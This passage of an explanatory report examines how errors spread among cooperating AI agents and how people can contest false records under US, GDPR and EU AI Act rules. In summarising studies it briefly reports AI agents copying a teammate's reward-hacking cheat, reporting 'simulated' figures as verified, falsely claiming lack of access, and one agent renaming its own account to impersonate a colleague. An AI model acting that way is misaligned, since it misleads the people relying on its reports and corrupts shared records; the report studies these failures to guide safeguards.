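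DHS switched off the new features. In July, a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which relied on an earlier settlement. For a time, a state's ability to check its voters against Social Security data depended on which lawsuit it had joined. In September, a divided appeals court refused to suspend the June ruling (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*).

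Three weeks later, the Supreme Court did suspend it in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting, so the expanded SAVE can operate while the appeal continues. In a dissent quoted in Knutson's *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (2026), Justice Jackson argued that burdening or disenfranchising "even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to the government from waiting.

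### Why an accurate checker can produce a bad list

SAVE's reported accuracy is 98%. Yet in Boone County, Missouri, more than half of the 74 voters on a list of suspected noncitizens were citizens. If 98% of the people on the list had been noncitizens, it would have included only one or two citizens.

Both figures can be correct. One may describe everyone officials check, and the other describes only the people the system flags. They can differ widely when the system is looking for something rare, and noncitizens are rare on voter rolls. Texas identified 2,724 potential noncitizens among its 18 million registered voters, and Louisiana found 390 among 2.8 million. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) also describes voting by noncitizens as rare.

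A hypothetical state has 1,000,000 registered voters, of whom 1,000 are noncitizens. Its checker catches 98% of the noncitizens and wrongly flags 0.1% of the citizens.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncitizens | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Citizens | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| All voters | 1,979 | 998,021 | 1,000,000 |

The checker is right about 99.9% of voters, but half of the people on its list are citizens. Although it is very unlikely to flag any one citizen, there are 999 times as many citizens as noncitizens. If only 100 of the million voters were noncitizens, the same checker would catch 98 of them and flag about 1,000 citizens, so 91% of the list would be wrong. Nobody can tell how reliable a flag is without at least a rough estimate of the proportion of noncitizens among the voters, which is called the base rate.

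These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for SAVE. Texas flagged only 0.015% of its voters, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 0.1% of its citizens. Even so, an investigation in Travis County, Texas, found that a quarter of the people flagged there had already proved their citizenship. The share who were citizens could be higher, since others may never have had to prove it.

An average error rate also doesn't show who is wrongly flagged. Suppose 50,000 of the million voters are naturalised citizens, and all 999 wrongly flagged voters are among them because their Social Security records are out of date. Naturalised citizens then have a 2% risk of being wrongly flagged, twenty times the average for all citizens, while citizens by birth have no risk.

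A second check can help greatly. If an analyst looks up naturalisation records and clears 95% of the citizens on the list, about 50 citizens remain alongside the 980 noncitizens, or 5% of those still listed. This is the best argument for the manual review that Sauer describes. But the review works only if the analyst has different evidence, because a second look at the same Social Security entry would clear nobody.

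### When several sources are really one

People reasonably trust a claim more when several sources agree on it. But if the sources copied the claim from one another, their agreement is false corroboration, because it adds no evidence even though it seems to.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 mortgage applicants are behind on a loan. Before seeing any records, a lender should assume a 5% chance that a given applicant is behind. The lender then consults a source that reports 90% of the people who are behind and, by mistake, 5% of those who aren't. The source will report 450 of the 500 people who are behind and 475 of the other 9,500. If it reports an applicant, the chance that she is behind is 450 out of 925, or about 49%.

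If two more sources were equally reliable and made independent errors, all three would correctly report about 365 of the 500 people who are behind (500 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly report about one of the other 9,500 (9,500 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2). If all three report that an applicant is behind, there is a 99.7% chance that they are right.

But if the second and third sources copy the first, they will list the same 925 people, including any listed by mistake. The lender now has three matching records, but the chance that they are correct is still 49%. A lender that treated the copies as independent would be almost certain that the record was correct, when it is slightly more likely to be wrong.

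Many real sources fall somewhere in between. If the second and third sources each have an even chance of copying the first, and otherwise are checked independently, three matching reports imply a chance of about 76%. The lender therefore has to know both how accurate each source is and how much the sources depend on one another.

In Elizabeth's mortgage application, a single late payment may be counted several times. All three bureaus report it because the bank sent it to all of them. Her credit score looks like a further sign of risk, but it is low because of the same late payment. The lender's agent then mentions the loan in a summary, and the agent that applies the lender's policy may count that summary as well.

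Each credit report lists the lender and the account, which makes it easy to notice some cases where several reports repeat the same error. A statement in a shared data store may list neither. If recipients can't trace each statement to its origin, they could mistake five copies of one misposted payment for five independent sources that agree.

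## How errors spread among AI agents

In an error cascade, one agent's error spreads through other agents that rely on its output. Suppose an agent at Elizabeth's mortgage lender summarises her file and writes that she is behind on two car loans, although her credit report lists only one. A second agent applies the lender's policy to the summary and declines her application. A third enters "declined, multiple delinquencies" in the shared store, where another lender's agent finds it and asks her for a larger deposit.

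If no other agent had used the summary, the lender could have fixed the mistake by editing a sentence. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, a cascade begins when a receiving agent accepts a wrong output as valid input, and the consequences often broaden at each step. Agents built on the same AI model are also more likely to share blind spots, which makes them worse at catching one another's errors.

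Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted on a programming task then cheated themselves. Correcting a false statement would not stop this, because what spreads is a behavior.

To study how false claims cascade between agents, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count a claim as adopted if the agent's output states it or if the agent's conclusion would fail without it. Mentioning a claim in order to reject it does not count. The agent that declined Elizabeth may never have mentioned two car loans, but it adopted the claim if it would have approved her with only one. A lender that searched its files for "two car loans" would therefore find the summary but could miss the decision that relied on it.

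### When an error grows and when it fades

Xie and colleagues model a cascade much as epidemiologists model an infection. Agents exchange messages in rounds. In each round, an agent that has adopted the false claim has a fixed chance of passing it to each agent that reads its output. This is the transmission rate, β. It also has a fixed chance of dropping the claim, perhaps because it notices a contradiction. This is the correction rate, δ. If sᵢ is the chance that agent i holds the claim in one round, its chance in the next round is

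(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold the claim and got it from at least one of the others, since the product is the chance that all of them failed to pass it on.

While few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies to (1 − δ)sᵢ + β∑sⱼ. The error grows at first if the transmission rate β times the largest eigenvalue of the communication graph is greater than the correction rate δ. The graph records who reads whom, and its largest eigenvalue is roughly the average number of contacts per agent, with extra weight on well-connected agents.

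Suppose five agents have a transmission rate of 0.1 and a correction rate of 0.3. If they all read one another's output, each has four contacts and the eigenvalue is 4. If they form a two-way chain, in which each agent reads only its immediate neighbours, the eigenvalue is about 1.73.

| Arrangement | Eigenvalue | Transmission × eigenvalue | Correction | Early change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
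| Fully connected | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | grows by 10% |
| Two-way chain | 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.30 | shrinks by about 13% |

If each agent starts with a 1% chance of holding the claim, after ten rounds the average chance is about 2.4% in the fully connected group and 0.24% in the chain. This difference comes only from the connections, since the agents are equally careful in both cases. With these rates, growth under the full formula levels off when each agent has about a 22% chance of holding the claim, because corrections then cancel out new adoptions.

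The condition can be badly wrong about one-way chains, where each agent reads only the agent before it. The eigenvalue of such a chain is 0, so the condition implies that an error will fade at any positive correction rate. Yet when Xie and colleagues ran a one-way chain of five agents, about 92% ended up repeating the planted text. The eigenvalue measures whether a claim can return to earlier agents and reinforce itself, which is impossible in a one-way chain. But the transmission rate was 0.92, so a single pass was enough to reach nearly every agent. The agents handling Elizabeth's application form such a chain, so her lender should not take a low eigenvalue as a sign of safety. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

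The rates are also hard to estimate. In that test, the estimated correction rates were unsurprisingly close to zero, because the planted text was a random codeword that agents had no reason to correct. But fitting the model to logs of meaningful false claims still gave correction rates no higher than 0.02. The example above uses a much higher rate of 0.3.

### Where the error enters

Xie and colleagues also planted an outdated piece of information in teams of three or four agents, built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% had. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

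These figures probably overstate the danger from everyday mistakes, because the researchers put the error into an agent's standing instructions, which agents generally follow. When they inserted a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final product, except in one setting where it got through in 46.7% of runs. Rewording the claim to fit the agents' usual way of working raised the rate to at least 76.7% in every framework but one. An honest error in a credit summary lies somewhere between these cases, because nobody designed it to persuade, but it arrives in the expected format from an agent that the next agent has to rely on.

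How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it. Two of the frameworks used a manager that handed out work and collected the results. When the error started with the manager, the adoption rate was 100%. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, since a worker's error spreads only if the manager adopts it.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar gap in question-answering teams. They ran each question with and without a planted error, using three open Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents. A factual error in the input shared by all the agents lowered the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error given to only one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had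 the correct version.

In Elizabeth's application, the agent that extracts figures from her credit report is in the more dangerous position because the later agents may never open the report. They would then all depend on the figures it extracted, with no correct version to compare them with.

Yu, Lu and colleagues developed REPA, a method for predicting such losses from the behaviour of individual agents. It measures how much each agent's output changes when its input changes, and combines these responses in the order in which the agents work. Its predictions of how strongly an error would affect the final output had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A simpler method that predicted the final effect directly from the planted error scored 0.47.

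REPA is better at ranking than at predicting amounts. The team also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions in ten settings, seven of which are subjects such as DNA and blockchain. On this benchmark, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error in the predicted size of the effect ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A lender could use such a tool to decide which of several designs to avoid, but it would be rash to promise, based on its predictions, that an error will reach fewer than, say, 5% of applicants.

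### Many errors disappear along the way

In some studies, agents removed more errors than they passed on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. They split every answer into individual claims and used both reference facts and an AI judge to score the claims from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that lacked support.

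In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, weakened another 19.4%, left 21.3% uncorrected and made 7.3% worse.

The improvement may be partly due to the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the first agent's average in the chains, and LLaMA-3-70B's is identical to the third agent's, so the models appear to have worked in a fixed order, with the best scorer last. In a separate comparison, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, which is lower than the 0.42 it scored when it went first. Reading other agents' answers therefore does seem to have helped, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

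Factual accuracy also fell in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, compared with 0.792 for a single agent. Later agents sometimes removed true statements along with unsupported ones. A cautious agent could likewise delete "she has since paid in full" from a summary about Elizabeth because it could not confirm the statement. The summary would then contain fewer unsupported claims but give a worse picture of her.

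*MASIF* (2026) covers errors partway through the work of agent teams. Of 1,930 errors with a clear outcome, agents absorbed or repaired 72.2% and carried 27.8% forward unresolved. Most often, the agent that made the error fixed it almost immediately or worked around it, for instance by trying a different query or tool.

That detail helps reconcile this result with the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues saw. An agent can often tell that a search has failed because it gets nothing useful back, but a false record of a late payment looks exactly like a true one. Wrong records may therefore survive more often than the average error in these studies, although none of the researchers tested that directly.

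### Evidence that agents had and did not use

When an error survives, the log often already contains the information needed to stop it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. Errors typically entered early, about 18% of the way through a run. Agents then reused the wrong information at a median of five recorded points, with a range of two to eight, before the failure became visible.

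In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Usually an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

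The pattern was strongest in Magentic-One, a system where one agent directs several specialists. Contradicting evidence was present in 90% of its 29 runs, but Wang and colleagues describe it as unused.

These percentages come from a sample that contains only failures, so they don't measure how often agents notice such evidence and go on to succeed. Contradictions are also easier to spot for a reader who already knows that the run failed. An AI model annotated the runs, and humans did not systematically check its work, though it placed the origin within one step of the point that human annotators had marked as decisive in 59% of the cases where a comparison was possible.

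### False claims that outlive their source

In most of these experiments, the agents finished one task and stopped, but agents that keep memories can carry an error into later work. Yu, Wang and colleagues compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory (*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, 2026).

The team invented 540 false claims about things that do not exist and tested them on ten AI models. In each group of six agents, one promoted the claim and the other five judged it for themselves. Over ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private memories. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find in their searches.

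When simply asked about the claims, models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a group, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%. Qwen3-32B went from accepting none of the claims to accepting an average of 94.5%. Newer commercial models accepted fewer, averaging 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5.

In groups built on two small models, the researchers then silenced the promoter after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. The remaining agents no longer needed the promoter because they had one another's articles and their own notes.

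A deliberate campaign to spread a falsehood is a harsher test than a misposted payment, but the simulated agents were in much the same position as a lender's agent that has no independent knowledge of whether Elizabeth paid in March. They could not have learned the truth in training, and nothing on the simulated web refuted the claim. The claim that Elizabeth paid late is also very plausible, and the Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims, compared with 82.4% of the impossible ones.

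The results also don't fully fit the epidemic model. Most language models reached similar levels of acceptance whether their agents were fully connected or split into two communities, and the fully connected groups took longest to settle on a claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours hear more conflicting messages, but the formula that Xie and colleagues use lets neighbours only pass on an error, never persuade an agent to drop it. The shared web probably matters too, because it linked all the agents however the researchers arranged their conversations. A shared store of applicant records would link lenders in the same way.

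### Why late corrections do less

By the time a correction arrives, other work may depend on the error. If the lender corrects the number of Elizabeth's car loans straight away, it only has to change one sentence. A week later, the correction conflicts with the summary, the refusal and the stored reason for the refusal, which all agree because they rest on the same error. An agent that mistakes this agreement for independent evidence may reject the correction.

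Xie and colleagues measured how many rounds of contaminated work had accumulated when they intervened at different steps. The average was 1.0 at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth, and 3.9 at the sixth. These averages show that a later correction has more work to undo, but they do not measure how often late corrections fail.

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested more directly what works after a claim has spread. They compared two precautions in place from the start with two corrections that began in the sixth round, after the promoter had stopped.

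| Measure | Agents accepting the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Label the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Remind agents to think independently | 79.7% |
| Publish articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Send a correction to every agent | 27.8% |

Telling agents to be careful had little effect. Publishing a refutation helped more, but agents had to find it among the articles supporting the claim. Sending the correction directly to every agent worked best, though more than a quarter of them still accepted the claim.

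Noticing an error is not enough to contain it, either. Xie and colleagues built a filter that intercepts messages between agents and splits them into individual claims. If a claim contradicts those already confirmed, the filter blocks it and sends the message back to be rewritten. Depending on the setting, it also checks uncertain claims against outside evidence. The filter kept planted errors out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs on average, but the rate fell to 58.3% in the worst combination of framework and setting.

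The team then kept the detection but removed the blocking and the rollback, the step that returns a bad message for rewriting. The system still identified false claims, but it let other agents use them. The success rate dropped to 3.1%, barely better than the 2.2% with no filter, while the system still used nearly five times as many tokens as it did without the filter.

Blocking errors can also block useful work. One rival safeguard kept the error out of the final product in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended with a result that was both usable and free of the error. A lender could keep every false summary out of its shared store by processing no applications, so it has to track how much useful work gets done as well as how many errors it stops.

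An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and it came back in another form. Restoring an agent to its earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

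It therefore helps to know where to intervene. Yu, Lu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions, then restored the instructions of just one agent. When the REPA method chose that agent, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.31, almost matching the 0.32 of a healthy system. In a separate test, REPA found the source of the fault 77% of the time, while choosing the agent whose output had changed most found it 43% of the time. The agent with the most obvious problem is often downstream of the one that caused it. A wrong entry in memory would be harder to repair than missing instructions, though, because other agents may already have copied it.

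### From one system to several institutions

Most of these tests put all the agents inside one system, where the researchers could read every message. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a network of separate institutions. It covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records and contract negotiations. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had documents that the others could not see. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

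The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against its source. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but they accepted statements about documents and systems without checking them. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others believed it and stopped trying. Some final reports described a document as "not provided" when an agent that nobody had contacted had it.

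Two parties to the same deal could also file different versions of it, because nothing in the messaging system compared them. Final records sometimes no longer showed whose instructions had authorised an action. In some successful runs, the agents avoided mismatched filings by comparing their terms line by line before filing. This takes little effort, and two institutions that share a record could require it.

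Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose failures and do not estimate how common each one is in practice. Still, agents did not check sources across many runs and several recent models, and this is the finding most likely to hold between real institutions. A bank's agent would find it harder to check a rival's records than a colleague's, and it might have no legal right to see the rival's.

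The speeds and percentages from the other experiments are much less likely to carry over. An agent in a test may read its neighbours' output ten times in a row, whereas a lender may look up an applicant only once. This would slow a cascade, but it would also give agents fewer chances to notice a contradiction. The tests also show little about lasting damage. No run in the sample from Wang and colleagues changed a shared or outside system, though they describe one outside the sample that did. In a simulated company, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The false name was still there at the end, and resetting the agent's memory would not have removed it.

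Many of the models are also out of date. The failed runs come from older public collections, and the REPA tests used only open Qwen models. Better models may make fewer initial errors and catch more of the errors they receive, but more capable models have not reliably been more resistant. The largest Qwen model that Yu, Lu and colleagues tested was initially the most accurate, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when its team shared a false input. In the memory experiments, Qwen3-32B was more easily misled than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

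The remedies depend even more on having a single operator. Sending a correction to every agent requires knowing which agents exist. A filter has to sit on every channel between them, and REPA needs the inputs and outputs of each agent it models. Elizabeth's mortgage lender could do all this for its own agents, but it could not correct the other lender's agent, which asked her for a larger deposit, unless it could reach that agent and knew that it had read the entry.

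## What it takes for a person to be able to contest a record

Suppose Elizabeth learns that the mortgage lender's shared store describes her application as "declined, multiple delinquencies". She has one car loan and has always paid it on time, but that alone does not remove the entry. She needs a way to dispute it with someone who can change it, which is what contestability means.

Six conditions must hold for Elizabeth to contest a record. She has to learn that the record exists and be able to see it. She needs standing, meaning that whoever holds the record has to accept a challenge from her. She must be able to submit evidence, and that evidence must reach a reviewer with the power to change the record. She also has to get an answer, with reasons, by a deadline.

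If one condition is missing, the others are of little use. A good complaints process doesn't help someone who never hears about the record, like the Texas voter who lost her registration without her knowledge. If a lender tells Elizabeth only that "partner data" counted against her, she may send proof of her income when the problem is a car loan. If she has no standing, the store's operator could tell her that only a lender may ask for a change. If the operator takes her complaint but no documents, it will probably just compare the entry with the summary it came from, and the two will match even if both are wrong.

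Even if Elizabeth sends her bank statements, a call-centre worker might agree with her but have no permission to edit the stored entry. Someone who does have permission might take six months to correct it, and by then another buyer has the house. If the reply says only that the lender has "verified" the entry, Elizabeth can't tell whether anybody looked at her statements or what else to send.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists similar failures, including a credit bureau that admits an error but does not update the record. Stewart also examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions in 19 countries. Among the 120 cases that had ended, people who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system treated them succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who had obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11.

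That gap surely overstates how much evidence helps. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove. Stewart, who coded every case alone, also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases can usually do. In six cases, people had full access and still lost because a US law shields online platforms from liability.

### Explanation, oversight, appeal and correction

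The explanation "You have multiple delinquencies" can accurately tell Elizabeth why the lender declined her, even if the record behind it is false. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) add that an explanation does not show whether the institution followed its own rules. They propose writing those rules in a form that software can check, then testing a contested decision against them. For example, a lender might forbid its agents to cite a delinquency that is not on the applicant's current credit report. To check this later, the lender would have to keep the data the agents saw and the version of the software they ran, because both may have changed by the time the applicant complains.

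Human oversight means that somebody at the lender watches or approves what the agents do. That person may never hear from Elizabeth and may see only the summary that misled the agents. An appeal lets her speak, but it concerns only one decision. She could win the mortgage while the entry stays in the store for the next lender to find. With correction, the lender can fix the entry but still let the refusal stand. Correction can also happen without her, as when her bank found the misplaced payment in June.

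Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the first decision was sound, so Elizabeth would get advice to catch up on a payment she has already made.

They also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the first. This matters for records because a person may have only the first kind. Elizabeth's bank statement shows that the money left her account in March, which is good reason to investigate. The proof that the bank credited it to another customer is in the bank's ledger. She would lose if she had to prove the whole error before anyone investigated.

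### What evidence should change the outcome

Huang and Grote describe a loan applicant, Aisha, whose bank rejects her because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Lenders often explain a refusal by naming a change that would have reversed it. If the bank says that a lower debt-to-income ratio would have been enough, Aisha can calculate her ratio and notice the mistake. But "you would have qualified with a larger deposit" may be equally true and wouldn't help her find the error. Lenders could more simply show applicants their data and ask whether it is right. People overlook errors in their own files, so this wouldn't guarantee that every error comes to light, though Huang and Grote think it would.

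Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask which evidence should oblige an institution to reverse its decision. One kind is proof that the decision was based on wrong data. Elizabeth, who was refused a loan, has grounds to contest the refusal if she can prove what the true data are and that the model would decide differently with them. A lender that trusts its model can't reasonably keep the refusal once the model approves her on the true data. To find out whether it would, she needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, a limited number of chances to run the model on data she supplies.

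She may also have relevant facts that are not among the model's fixed inputs, such as a letter in which her bank admits a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to accept such material because a person can take it into account even when the model can't.

A person can also contest a decision on the ground that equally good models disagree about it. Suppose a lender could equally well have chosen any of 100 models, and 30 would approve Elizabeth while 70 would reject her. Whatever the right decision is, at least 30 of the models get it wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that her data is correct. If all 100 models use the same false record of a late payment, they may all agree on the wrong decision.

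The test for wrong data doesn't cover every case in which Elizabeth needs a record corrected. If the lender would have declined her anyway because of her income, correcting the false entry would not change the decision (d̂(x) = d̂(x̃)), so the test gives her no grounds to contest it. But the entry would stay in her record and could change the next lender's decision. People therefore need to be able to contest a record even when it has not yet affected a decision.

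### Who may contest, and who has to answer

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on a proposed set of ethical principles for AI, which included contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed contestability or related ideas such as appeal and redress. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability was a principle in itself or a means to fairness and accountability, and they left four practical questions open: what people may contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review people get.

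Some wanted people to be able to challenge a system's design and training data as well as its output. Others wanted lawyers, public bodies or groups of affected people to be able to act for an individual. One group of academics argued that whoever has the power to fix the problem should be held accountable. This rule is sensible for a chain of agents, but in Elizabeth's case it would make several institutions accountable, since the bank can fix its ledger and only the store's operator can fix the store.

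Most submissions suggested using the reviews that already exist for human decisions, from internal complaints to the courts. An internal reviewer can reverse a decision quickly but works for the institution that made it. An outside reviewer is more independent but slower and usually more expensive. Lyons and colleagues doubt that procedures designed for human errors will suit automated ones, and ask how human reviewers would keep up with the volume of decisions. Companies and academics wrote most of the submissions, so these are not the views of the people most likely to need a review.

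Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should create an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people deserve fair procedures. They place such rights on two scales, from precise rules to broad standards and from procedure to substance. "Answer within 30 days" is a precise procedural rule, while "delete information that is no longer relevant" is a broad standard about the result. A precise rule is easier to enforce against thousands of institutions, but an institution can meet the deadline with a useless answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for both kinds of protection: an impartial review on a defined timeline, and an explanation and remedy that make sense under publicly stated terms.

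### Rights in the United States

In the United States, a lender, landlord or employer that turns someone down because of a consumer report must tell her so in an adverse-action notice, name the company that supplied the report, and say that she can get a free copy and dispute it. An employer must also give her a copy before turning her down. She can ask the company for her file at any time.

A different law requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit, or to tell the applicant that she may ask for them. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) mistakenly assigns this duty to the credit bureau, which usually doesn't know why the lender refused. Elizabeth therefore has to work out what went wrong from both the lender's reasons and the bureau's file.

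These rights are strong where a recognised reporting company is involved, but they apply to the shared store only if its operator legally counts as one. If it doesn't, a lender that refuses Elizabeth credit because of what it found there has to disclose the nature of that information only if she asks in time. She would get a general description instead of a file.

### Rights in the European Union

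Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Elizabeth could ask any institution whether it holds data about her and get a copy. Under another article, she could have errors corrected. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If an institution relies on a contract or her consent to make such a decision, she has the right to have a person intervene, to give her view and to contest the outcome.

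It was unclear which company had made the "decision" when one produced a score and another acted on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and, broadly, how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose the weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

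The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). The German court in the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that the bank made the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what a person must be told about an automated credit assessment. A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of one. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, later gave her information indicating that her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believes that an answer would reveal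 a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case.

The court also said that a national court might accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote's example of Aisha shows why such an explanation could leave a false record hidden. But the court treated checking the data as a separate right, which CK can exercise by getting access to the data itself. A person looking for a wrong record should use that right first.

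CK's case also shows how much a deadline matters. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU was still clarifying what the company owed her, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation. A person has this right when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human made the final choice. But Article 86 gives her no right to submit evidence or to have anyone reconsider the decision.

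Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the duties on providers and deployers of these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Article 86 will probably start in practice on that date too, because it places a duty on the same deployers. But it is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk rules, so a lawyer could argue that the original date still holds.

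| Condition | US credit law | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the record | Notice after a refusal based on a report | Holder must inform her; she can also ask | Not covered |
| Seeing it | Free copy of the file | Copy of her data | Explanation only |
| Standing | For her own file | For her own data | After a harmful decision |
| Submitting evidence | Through a dispute | Yes | No |
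| Reviewer | Bureau must reinvestigate | A human, for automated decisions | None |
| Answer by a deadline | Usually 30 days | Usually one month | No set deadline |

The GDPR column may change. A separate proposal on data and privacy was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### A note that nobody cites

A letting agency's AI agent reads a false record of a late payment by Elizabeth and writes in its memory that she "may be unreliable". Months later, a mortgage lender's agent asks about her rent. The agency's agent replies that she always paid on time but recommends extra checks. The lender's agent then asks for a larger deposit and gives the size of the loan as its reason.

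Elizabeth does not meet the first condition. She could ask the agency for its data under the GDPR, and its answer should include the note, but she has no reason to suspect a company that has just confirmed her good record. If she contests the lender's decision, the reviewer will find the recommendation but not the note behind it. The SCHUFA ruling might help if the lender drew strongly on the agency's reply, but that ruling concerned a numerical score, so a court would have to extend it to a sentence in an agent's memory.

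Both institutions would need to log what their agents read before answering. The agency could then rerun the exchange many times without the note, and the lender could rerun its decision many times without the recommendation. If the request for a larger deposit mostly disappears, the note affected the decision, whatever reason the lender gave. Elizabeth can't do any of this herself, so an institution has to look for uncited influences before she complains.

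### A score from six institutions

Suppose a company scores tenants by starting at 100 and subtracting points for problems reported by six institutions. Elizabeth loses 12 points for the bank's report, 9 for her former landlord's, 8 for a court-records firm's, 6 for the phone company's, 5 for her employer's and 4 for the insurer's. She ends up with 56, below the pass mark of 65.

The phone company's report and the insurer's report are both wrong. Correcting only the phone company's would raise her score to 62, and correcting only the insurer's would raise it to 60, neither of which is enough to pass. Correcting both would raise it to 66, and she would pass. But a reviewer who handles the two complaints separately, and asks each time whether that correction alone would have changed the outcome, will reject both.

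When the score is a simple sum, the reviewer can spot this easily. When an AI agent weighs the reports, there may be no points to add up, and six reports allow 63 combinations of corrections. Huang and Grote describe the same rapid growth in the number of explanations a person might need. The company that produces the score should therefore consider all her challenges together and rerun the score once with every proven correction included.

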